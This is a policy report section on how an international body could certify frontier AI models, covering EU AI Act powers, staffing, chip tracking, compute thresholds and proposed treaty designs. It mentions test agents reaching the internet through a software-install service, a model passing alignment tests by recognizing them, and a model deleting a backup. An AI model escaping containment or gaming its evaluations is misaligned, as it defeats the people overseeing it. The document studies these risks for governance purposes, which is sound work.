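Testers run this risk because, to find out how well a model can hack, they remove its safeguards and give it a realistic network to attack. One wrong setting can then connect it to the real internet. The Hugging Face case shows that cutting the obvious connections may not be enough, because the agents communicated through a service they needed for installing software.

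A certifier would therefore need its own engineers to build and watch the test environment, and someone with the authority to stop a run at once. It would also be a target for theft. In March 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for publicly available models, though METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. A certifier that held the weights of several companies' unreleased models would attract much more capable attackers. It could avoid holding the weights by testing at each developer's offices, but it would then depend on the developer's equipment and containment.

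### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission comes closest to being able to compel access from developers in other countries. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which cover foreign developers that offer their models in the EU.

The European Commission can demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge whether the developer complies or if it suspects a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses access can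 be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power is much stronger than anything UK AISI or CAISI has. It resembles Europe's power over foreign airlines, since an American developer has to cooperate only if it wants European customers. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission might therefore have had no right to examine it. The Act's articles on model evaluation also don't give officials a right to enter a developer's offices or sit beside its engineers, and the voluntary arrangement between METR and Anthropic goes further in that respect.

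### Staff and money

An AI certifier would not need a very large budget by the standards of existing agencies. The IAEA spends about a tenth of its €436.1 million operating budget on nuclear safety and security. WHO's fee forecast implies that prequalification costs roughly $40 million a year.

UK AISI has had about £66 million a year, more than the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear safety and security. CAISI has had much less, and Congress set aside at most $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. This work has funding, but it is unevenly spread and much of it comes from donors who could stop giving.

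Computing could become a large expense for a certifier. A hundred investigations like METR's at OpenAI would use about $40 million of computing at METR's estimated price. If developers supplied the computing free, as OpenAI did, they could also limit how much analysis the certifier did.

Skilled people are harder to find than money. METR and Apollo have put six people each into Anthropic and OpenAI. The IAEA's team for a single review in China was twice as large as those two teams combined, and it only had to compare a regulator's practice with published standards. A frontier developer can also offer a good AI researcher shares that may be worth far more than a UN salary.

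### Borrowing experts

The IAEA, ICAO and WHO all solve this problem by borrowing staff, mostly from national regulators. An AI certifier could borrow staff from the AI security institutes. But only a few countries have institutes with experience of frontier models, and those institutes would have to lend people they are already short of.

The certifier could also take people from the developers, who know the technology best. But an engineer on loan from an AI company would face the same conflict of interest as the Boeing employees who worked for the FAA, and might also own shares in the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. Such rules are sensible but further reduce the supply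 of experts, especially if someone who has worked inside one developer must wait before examining another.

Letting a developer choose its evaluator creates a different conflict of interest, since the developer may not invite a strict one back. Anthropic has proposed a system of ratings and assignments to prevent companies from seeking out the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder. An international certifier could go further and select every team itself. It could still let a developer object to an individual for a stated reason, as WHO does with its inspectors.

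Governments would probably object too. The US government is unlikely to let an official on loan from the Chinese government read OpenAI's training logs, however good the official's technical record. Russian and American regulators served together on the IAEA's mission to China, but they were examining how a regulator works, not the design of a product their own countries were racing to build.

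## Whether inspectors could detect uncertified training

Outside evaluators can examine only the work that a developer discloses. A company or government that could train a more powerful model in an undeclared data centre would have little reason to wait for a certificate. The IAEA's safeguards deal with the same problem for nuclear material, so they are a better guide than its safety reviews. IAEA inspectors check that a state's declarations are both correct and complete, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the declared site and counting the nuclear material, but completeness is harder to check because they have to show that nothing is hidden elsewhere.

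### What carries over from nuclear safeguards

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) covers 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Krawec looked for an AI equivalent of each, judged how feasible it would be, and discussed three in detail.

She gave the highest rating to the IAEA's database of public information. Software collects news reports, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts discard the irrelevant ones. Independent researchers could build the same kind of database for AI without anyone's permission. She rated voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Some states tell the agency more than they have to, for example about their trade in uranium ore concentrate, and AI developers already publish some information about their models. She gave a low rating to the physical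 inventory, an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a site. Its AI equivalent would list every chip and network component in a data centre, and only a body with legal authority could demand such a list.

These ratings measure how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how well it would detect cheating. A developer would not voluntarily report a secret training run. The inventory would be the most effective of the three at exposing missing chips, but it is also the hardest to introduce.

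Many of the other tools used in nuclear inspections depend on measuring nuclear material, so they cannot detect AI training. Inspectors can wipe a surface in a nuclear plant and send the cloth to a laboratory, which may find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has ended. Training a model leaves no such residue. If the operator deletes the records, chips used for training look much the same as chips used to answer customers' questions.

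The IAEA's practice of comparing independent sources also applies to AI, and Krawec recommends it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency's mix of inspections, cameras, sampling, satellite images and accounting with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities. But that success also depended on a tip from an exiled opposition group, which publicized the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, before IAEA inspectors had visited it. An AI inspectorate would probably need informants too.

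### What inspectors could watch

Chips are the best place to start, because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) says an authority could therefore record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre.

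Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research organization cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its separate catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips. Intelligence agencies and tax officials could presumably do better than researchers who rely on public records.

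Satellites can spot large data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. Data centres also draw a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while an office uses much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have a similar pattern, so high, steady electricity use is a reason to visit a building but doesn't prove what is inside.

Once inside, inspectors could check the training logs and the model's weights. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme by Yonadav Shavit in which each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights and records a digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors could later repeat a short stretch of the training from one of these copies, using the declared code and data. If the result did not closely match the next saved copy, the developer's account would be false. This is a good test of the developer's account, but it cannot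 reveal a data centre that inspectors do not know about.

### The MIRI drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty with unusually specific rules on verification. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would regulate training by the number of arithmetic operations involved:

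- Up to 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval first and inspectors could monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.
- For models that predate the agreement, further training above 10²³ would be illegal.

Before a run in the middle band, the state would report the code, the data and the expected number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour.

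The chip rules support these limits. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would register the chips in these clusters, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

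A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same thresholds but would create an agency with a 15-member council. It would let a developer start a training run in the middle band if the agency had not responded within 30 days, though the agency could extend the deadline repeatedly. Both texts describe their numbers as guesses.

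A certifier could use the same mechanisms without the ban, requiring a certificate for any training run above some compute threshold. It would probably set a higher threshold than MIRI's, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ for its stricter duties, but Ansari points out that the threshold relies on developers' own compute figures.

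### Hiding a thousand chips

Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed in a common number format. A run at MIRI's upper limit would then take:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ chip-seconds ≈ 29,000 chip-days

A developer could therefore finish the training run with 1,000 chips in 29 days. The table compares this run with one a hundred times larger. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think it would be to find a cluster of each size.

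| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 290 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 290 days | 79 years | Quite difficult below this size |

On these figures, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues assume faster arithmetic and estimate two years, which they consider slow enough to leave such small clusters unmonitored.

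A cluster of 1,000 chips would be easy to hide from a satellite. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a figure of 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, which implies about 1.3 megawatts for 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the cluster's cooling units would resemble those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. They cite a program that searched satellite images for data centres and found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records would not narrow the search much, because the world has somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least the cluster's size.

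Purchase records and employees are more promising sources of evidence. At the prices MIRI gives, 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, so there would be invoices, and someone would have to install the chips. But those chips would be only 0.005% of the world's frontier AI chips, and an inspectorate could easily overlook a gap that small in its accounts.

Inspectors would be much more likely to detect training above a limit of 10²⁶. A developer would need 10,000 chips for most of a year or 100,000 for a month, and a site with 10,000 chips normally has large cooling towers beside a fairly small building. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single analysis. They also cannot rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A private company would struggle to do this without its government noticing, but a major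 government might manage it on a military base.

### How the limits could fail

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 1,000 chips for 29 days would take 37 chips for the same time after three years. Lowering the threshold every year to keep up would force inspectors to look for ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the threshold fell, the search for hidden sites would fail first, while monitoring of known chips would remain more effective.

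In response, MIRI proposes restricting the research itself, with interviews and whistleblower protections to check that scientists comply. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Such restrictions may be workable under a treaty meant to halt progress, but a certifier that expected developers to keep building better models could hardly forbid them to look for better methods. Any threshold it chose might therefore be useful for only a few years.

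Developers can also divide training among several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Rahman, who works at MIRI, estimates that training spread over many small sites could exceed existing and proposed thresholds, though the largest runs he models go far beyond published experiments. He recommends chip registries, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections. A registry is particularly useful because distributed training wastes computation and so needs more chips in total.

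A developer can also improve a model without another large training run. MIRI's lower limit for older models covers some post-training, which is further training of an existing model. But a company can also let a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which uses the chips in much the same way as serving customers does. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors could verify the absence of new training much more easily than the absence of forbidden work by existing models. They suggest, among other measures, connecting chips with cables that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training one. Newer training methods need less communication between chips, so this may not work for long.

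### Checks that reveal little

Inspections could expose trade secrets and, in some data centres, military secrets. MIRI's draft would let inspectors read code and data on site but not remove any storage devices. It would also allow more automated checks at sensitive sites. A skilled inspector could still remember a valuable training method, so engineers are working on ways to check how a company uses its chips without learning much about the model.

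Ansari rated 20 hardware-related measures by how close they are to use. Few of the most discreet ones are ready:

| Check | What inspectors would learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to a data centre | How many chips are there and whether they are on | Usable now |
| Software that classifies chip activity | Whether the work resembles training | Tested where operators cooperate |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where the chip is | Needs engineering but no basic research |
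| Secure area on a chip | That a stated program ran, without its contents | On sale for other uses, but not secure enough for a treaty |
| Fingerprints of training logs | Whether the declared training took place | Needs research |
| Operation counter built into a chip | How much computation the chip has done | No working prototype |
| Digital keys held by several governments | That all of them approved a run | Exists only on paper |

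The timing check works because no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip answers a coded question from a trusted computer within a hundredth of a second, it cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. That is precise enough to show that a chip registered in Ireland has not gone to Japan. Ansari cites an estimate that the trusted computers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

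Software that classifies chip activity is further along, and has identified training with 95% accuracy in one dataset. But false alarms would be a problem. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 jobs, 10 of which are secret training runs, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would catch nine or ten of the secret runs, but wrongly flag about 500 other jobs. Inspectors would need a second, more discreet test before demanding to see anyone's code.

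In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested such software against users trying to fool it. Researchers have since begun collecting data for such tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites measurements of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips, some of which were secretly training a model while supposedly serving customers. The researchers know when the training took place, so they can count missed cases and false alarms.

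Rival governments would also have to trust the monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster so that both sides could verify it later. The design is still schematic, and it does not address whether a developer's declared work is allowed.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) is fairly optimistic and describes workable ways to verify several kinds of agreement. Ansari is more cautious, because the measures a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. Until then, inspectors would have to spend a lot of time inside data centres, and companies and governments would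 have to accept the risk to their secrets.

### Detecting a run and judging the model

Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a model is aligned. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that states might ideally approve a safety case before dangerous development goes ahead, but it uses computing thresholds because AI safety is still too poorly understood. Scher and colleagues would similarly prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. When their inspectors approve a run, they confirm that its methods are on a list, not that the resulting model will be safe.

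The nuclear comparison is weakest here. An inspector can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that an inspector verifying an AI's capabilities has to be as capable as the AI. That is probably too strong, since a much less capable tester can notice that a model has deleted a backup. But a gap in capability is a serious problem for anyone trying to certify that a very capable model has no hidden aims.

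Detection would still help a certifier that had another way to judge alignment. Inspectors could compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the certifier tested the model that the declared run produced. They could also report a large run that had no certificate, though a government would have to stop it.

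## Proposed designs for an international certifier

An inspectorate that found an uncertified training run would still need a government to stop it. Some proposed designs would cut off trade or chips to countries that regulate badly, to give governments a reason to act. Another would let a network of government institutes order a pause. The heads of three leading AI companies would rely mainly on American law and access to the American market.

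### Certifying states and restricting their trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes jurisdictional certification in detail. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify each country's system of AI regulation. It would monitor companies directly only if a government asked it to, for example because the country could not afford its own regulator.

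The standards might require each country to issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to train or release a model above a set amount of computation, perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and would have to describe its data, training methods and hardware beforehand. To train large models at all, it would need a second licence, granted on the basis of its security and past conduct. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The national regulator would grant all three, so the IAIO would never rule on a particular training run.

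The IAIO could not punish anyone either. Enforcement would come from its members' trade laws, in three steps:

1. Certified countries would refuse AI products if any country in the supply chain lacked a certificate.
2. They would stop selling chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.
3. Each country would have to write both restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

The third step deals with a common weakness of sanctions, which is that each country can leave enforcement to others. Suppose Brazil has a certificate, but its companies like a cheap chatbot from an uncertified country. With only the first two steps, Brazil might let the chatbot in, and if every country did the same, nobody would enforce the sanctions. With the third, Brazil would lose its own certificate for letting it in. The drawback, as Trager and colleagues admit, is that the system could collapse if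 one large market left, because the remaining members would have less to gain from keeping their restrictions.

A rough calculation shows which countries an import ban would influence. If a country's AI companies earn a yearly profit P, and a share s of it comes from certified countries, joining pays as long as:

Cost of meeting the standards < s × P

A company that earns $100 million a year, $60 million of it in certified countries, would do better to comply even if compliance cost $59 million. If it earned only $5 million in those countries, it would pay no more than $5 million to comply. The ban would therefore be weak while few countries had joined, and against any country with a huge home market.

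Enforcement through trade restrictions would be weakest against the United States. If the International AI Organization (IAIO) refused to certify American regulation, a participating country such as Canada would have to stop its hospitals and banks from using American models, which might hurt Canada more than the United States. Refusing to sell chips to the United States would not help much, because American companies design most of the world's AI chips.

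Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods involve uncertified AI. A furniture maker might use a model downloaded free from an uncertified country to design a chair, and nothing about the chair would reveal this. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Their design also leaves out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, so a government could escape the rules by moving a risky project to a military base.

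The evidence for trade restrictions comes mostly from other fields. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that most treaties failed to produce their intended effects but that those with a trade component did much better. They also note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. Jet engines, radar and better weather forecasts must explain much of that decline, so it is weak evidence for the effectiveness of ICAO's audits.

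The design appeals to governments mainly because it protects secrets. American and Chinese officials would each inspect their own country's companies, so neither country would have to show its training methods to foreigners. But the people who write the standards would need to know a good deal about those methods. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons, much as intelligence services share information with the IAEA without revealing their sources. Other governments might reasonably hesitate to adopt an expensive rule without knowing the reasons for it.

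Ho, Barnhart and colleagues are more cautious in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), although Trager also worked on that paper. They describe four bodies that governments might create: a panel to build scientific agreement on AI's risks, a joint project on safety research, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization. The last would write standards and help countries apply them. It might also monitor compliance, which could include issuing certificates or licences, but they expect this to be very difficult between geopolitical rivals. They don't settle how to persuade countries to join. One idea is to share advanced AI and its benefits with members, so that countries have a reason to join besides avoiding a penalty.

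### Chips in exchange for regulation

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) relies on access to chips instead of general trade to enforce oversight. It starts with national rules that become stricter over time. At first, a developer would only notify its government of a planned frontier training run. Later, it would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, and eventually it might have to wait for the regulator's approval. A company that refused oversight could not buy the huge number of chips it needed.

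An International AI Agency would then harmonize and monitor these national systems. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, a country could not import advanced chips unless the agency had certified its system. The agency would certify states, as the IAIO would, but the states would approve training runs before they started. That comes close to certification before scaling, though the developer's own government would still make the final decision.

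Unlike a ban on importing AI products, a ban on selling chips would let members keep using the AI they depend on, though they would lose some sales. It would also be easier to enforce. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The penalty would take effect slowly, since a country could go on using the chips it already had. It would also be hard to present as neutral, because Belfield would build on the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands already use to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Officials in Beijing might see the agreement as a continuation of those controls, and it would give them another reason to build up China's own chip industry.

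Belfield also assumes that frontier training will remain very expensive. He thinks a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms or distributed training let smaller developers keep up.

### A network that could order a pause

Of the proposed designs, the treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would grant the strongest power over individual developers. It would require any project above a set amount of computation to undergo audits of the model and of the company's risk management and security against theft. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

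The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. The lowest figure would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model whose writing often became incoherent within a page. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could develop models.

A network of institutes would still depend on the developer's home government to enforce its decisions. If the British, Japanese and Korean institutes voted to pause a training run in California, American officials would have to enforce the order, and Congress would first have to make such orders binding under American law.

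The treaty would also have to settle whether developers must prove that a model is safe or others must prove that it is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues quote UK AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet "act as a 'certification' function". Luca Righetti, whose work they discuss, expects policymakers to want proof of danger before they stop a project. He suggests designing tests that would convince them, such as a randomized trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety".

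For alignment, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the network or the developer bears the burden of proof. If the network had to prove that a model was misaligned, a model could pass by recognizing its tests and behaving well in them. A developer required to prove that its model was aligned could not do so with any existing method, so the network would have to stop every frontier training run or accept weaker evidence than the treaty required.

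### American bodies with international reach

In summer 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all called for outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three wanted the United States to set the terms but disagreed about whether the government should have the final say.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind bases his plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on Finra, the private, industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. By law, most firms that trade shares for the public must belong to Finra, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises Finra. Fortune (2026) reports that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies, so an AI version under another agency might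 need a new law.

Hassabis proposes that the new body define frontier models by their benchmark scores. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The tests would look for dangerous abilities and signs of deception, and the body would eventually write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

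Except for that slowdown, the plan covers finished models, not training runs. A regulator with a narrow remit can miss problems outside it, as Finra did. Its examiners regularly visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without uncovering his fraud, which was in an investment advisory business that Finra maintained was outside its authority. A review before release might similarly have missed the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not intend to release it.

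Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the FAA. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) describes mandatory third-party audits and a government that could shut down models with unacceptable risks. According to Coin Insider, the audits would cover loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. The agency would have enforcement power from the start. By contrast, the evaluator in a plan that OpenAI published eight days earlier could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

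Both plans would bind foreign developers through the American market. The FAA already does this with aircraft, since Airbus cannot sell a new type of airliner to American airlines until the FAA has accepted the plane's European certificate. A Chinese AI company would have a similar reason to cooperate if it wanted American customers, but could otherwise ignore the rules. The South African news site TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would compel developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models. Zhipu released its latest model as open source, so Americans could download and run it even if no company were allowed to sell it to them.

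Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a more international body. In February 2026 he said the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to change, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). By July he was calling for a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). Axios describes a body that would certify both countries and companies, using access to frontier models and markets as leverage.

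That leverage would work on a country that wants American models and has no good substitute, but it would be weaker where an open Chinese model is good enough. Membership might also be limited. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that, after the June summit of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, OpenAI's Chris Lehane described a forum for "the different democratic countries". A forum without China could agree on rules sooner, but it would not reassure Americans and the Chinese about each other's models.

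Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the companies' offer of common standards, provided that governments and civil society helped write the standards and that they were enforceable. Tom Wheeler, a Brookings fellow who once chaired the US communications regulator, said that if compliance is voluntary, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

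### One training run under three systems

A single case makes the differences between the existing international systems easier to see. Suppose Canada has an AI regulator that licenses large training runs, and a Canadian company plans to train a successor to its best model with 10²⁷ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip per second, the run would take 300,000 chips a little over three months.

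| | Nuclear-style peer review | Aviation-style audit | Medicine-style assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks | Regulators on loan from other countries, at Canada's invitation | Auditors from the international body, under an agreement that every member signs | Specialist assessors and inspectors, after the company applies |
| What they examine | Canada's laws, staff and licensing records | Whether Canada's regulator actually checks such runs | The model, the company's test data and its training records |
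| What they decide | Nothing binding; they make recommendations | Canada's score, and whether to issue a public warning | Whether to list the finished model |
| Who decides on the run | Canada's regulator | Canada's regulator | Canada's regulator |
| If they meet a refusal | Canada can decline the visit without penalty | Other governments may restrict Canadian AI products | The model stays off the list and loses buyers who rely on it |

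In a peer review, visiting reviewers might ask the regulator for its file on a company's planned training run. If nobody at the regulator could follow the company's safety case, the reviewers would recommend hiring someone who could, but the company could still start training the next morning. A follow-up team might return a few years later, but the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

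An aviation-style auditor would ask whether Canada requires a safety case before training, and ask for evidence of how officials checked the last one. If they had approved it without reading the test results, the auditor would mark the answer unsatisfactory, and a serious enough failure could lead to a public warning. Other governments might then refuse AI products from every Canadian company, including the careful ones. This would put real pressure on the Canadian government, but probably too late to affect this training run. ICAO gives a country about 90 days to fix a problem before publishing a warning, and by then the training would be almost over.

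Only the medicine-style assessors would examine the model itself, but it would not be available when they started. They could test its predecessor and, if the company agreed, copies of the new model saved during training. The listing would still apply to the finished model. If the assessment took 473 days, WHO's median, it would last nearly five times as long as the training.

Each system would also respond differently if the company, rather than Canada, refused to cooperate. Peer reviewers could only note that the regulator had not obtained the training records. An aviation-style auditor would expect the regulator to use its legal powers, and Canada would face the consequences if the regulator did not. A medicine-style certifier would close the application, but the company could continue training models and selling to anyone who did not need the certificate.

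None of these bodies could stop the run. Canada could require, as a condition of its own licence, that international assessors from the certifier approve the latest copy of the model before training continued past each stage. An aviation-style audit could then check that Canada enforced this rule. But Canada would have to give an international certifier the final decision on a Canadian company's project, a power that ICAO has never had over aircraft.

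Governments could act faster by changing what they buy. A dozen of them could agree without a treaty that their ministries, hospitals and armed forces will use only models the certifier has listed. The rule would apply equally to domestic and foreign developers, so it would look less like protectionism than an import ban would. It might also affect training, because a company about to spend billions of dollars on a model would want to know beforehand whether it was likely to pass. But if these governments accounted for only 5% of a developer's sales, the developer might accept the loss and keep its records closed. Banks and insurers could add pressure by requiring listed models too, but they would first need to trust the certificate.

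### What happened in Iran and Syria

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) looks at what international inspectors have achieved when governments did not cooperate. After informants exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iran, the IAEA investigated, found violations and reported them to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and long negotiations led to an agreement, in force from 2016, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with it.

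The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has stronger rights of access. It can send inspectors to any member state, in some cases with only 12 hours' notice. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's membership rights for violating the ban on chemical weapons. But tougher measures required action by the Security Council, where Russia, which supported Syria, had a veto.

Wasil still thinks that trusted inspectors are worth having, because governments negotiate better when they agree on the facts. He also doubts that an AI agreement has to last forever, since its purpose would be to buy time for safety research. His cases may be too pessimistic as a guide to certifying ordinary commercial models. Iran and Syria were hiding weapons programmes, while most AI developers want customers abroad, as airlines do. The cases are more relevant to the most powerful models, which governments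 may come to value for their military uses.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, supports an IAEA for AI but does not expect it to prevent every crisis. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, he argues that such a body would need access to large data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He expects rival governments to agree on some minimum standards, since none of them wants AI to go rogue or help terrorists make biological weapons. But he points out that Iran was being bombed even though the IAEA had both access and credibility there.

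Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Hardly anyone disputed the IAEA's main findings, yet the United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors cannot learn by measuring uranium. Similarly, an AI inspector might count every chip in a data centre and still miss that the company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing research.

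There might also be little time to respond to a violation. The Iran agreement aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that diplomats would have time to respond if it broke the rules. A dangerous change to an AI system might take months, but Brundage thinks it could also take hours or less. He suggests that AI systems might act as auditors and watch for such changes. They would have to be trustworthy, and rival governments might not accept an auditor built by one of the companies under inspection.

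### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also harder to detect, private companies do much of the research, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

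Hatz accepts that nuclear technology and AI differ greatly but argues that comparing them can still be useful, because researchers learn something even if they find that a nuclear method would fail for AI. The Baruch Plan also makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss today, because governments once seriously considered putting a dangerous technology under international control. This is a good defence of the research, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to pay for an AI inspectorate, which would need the borrowed methods to work.

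In one of the studies in the review, Jeffrey Ding examined American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. A shared test for alignment would probably be a complex case, since the testers might need to know how the developer trained the model.

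### Control by the strongest states and companies

A certifier led by the United States could become a tool of American policy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz also discusses, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to take the same view of any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead.

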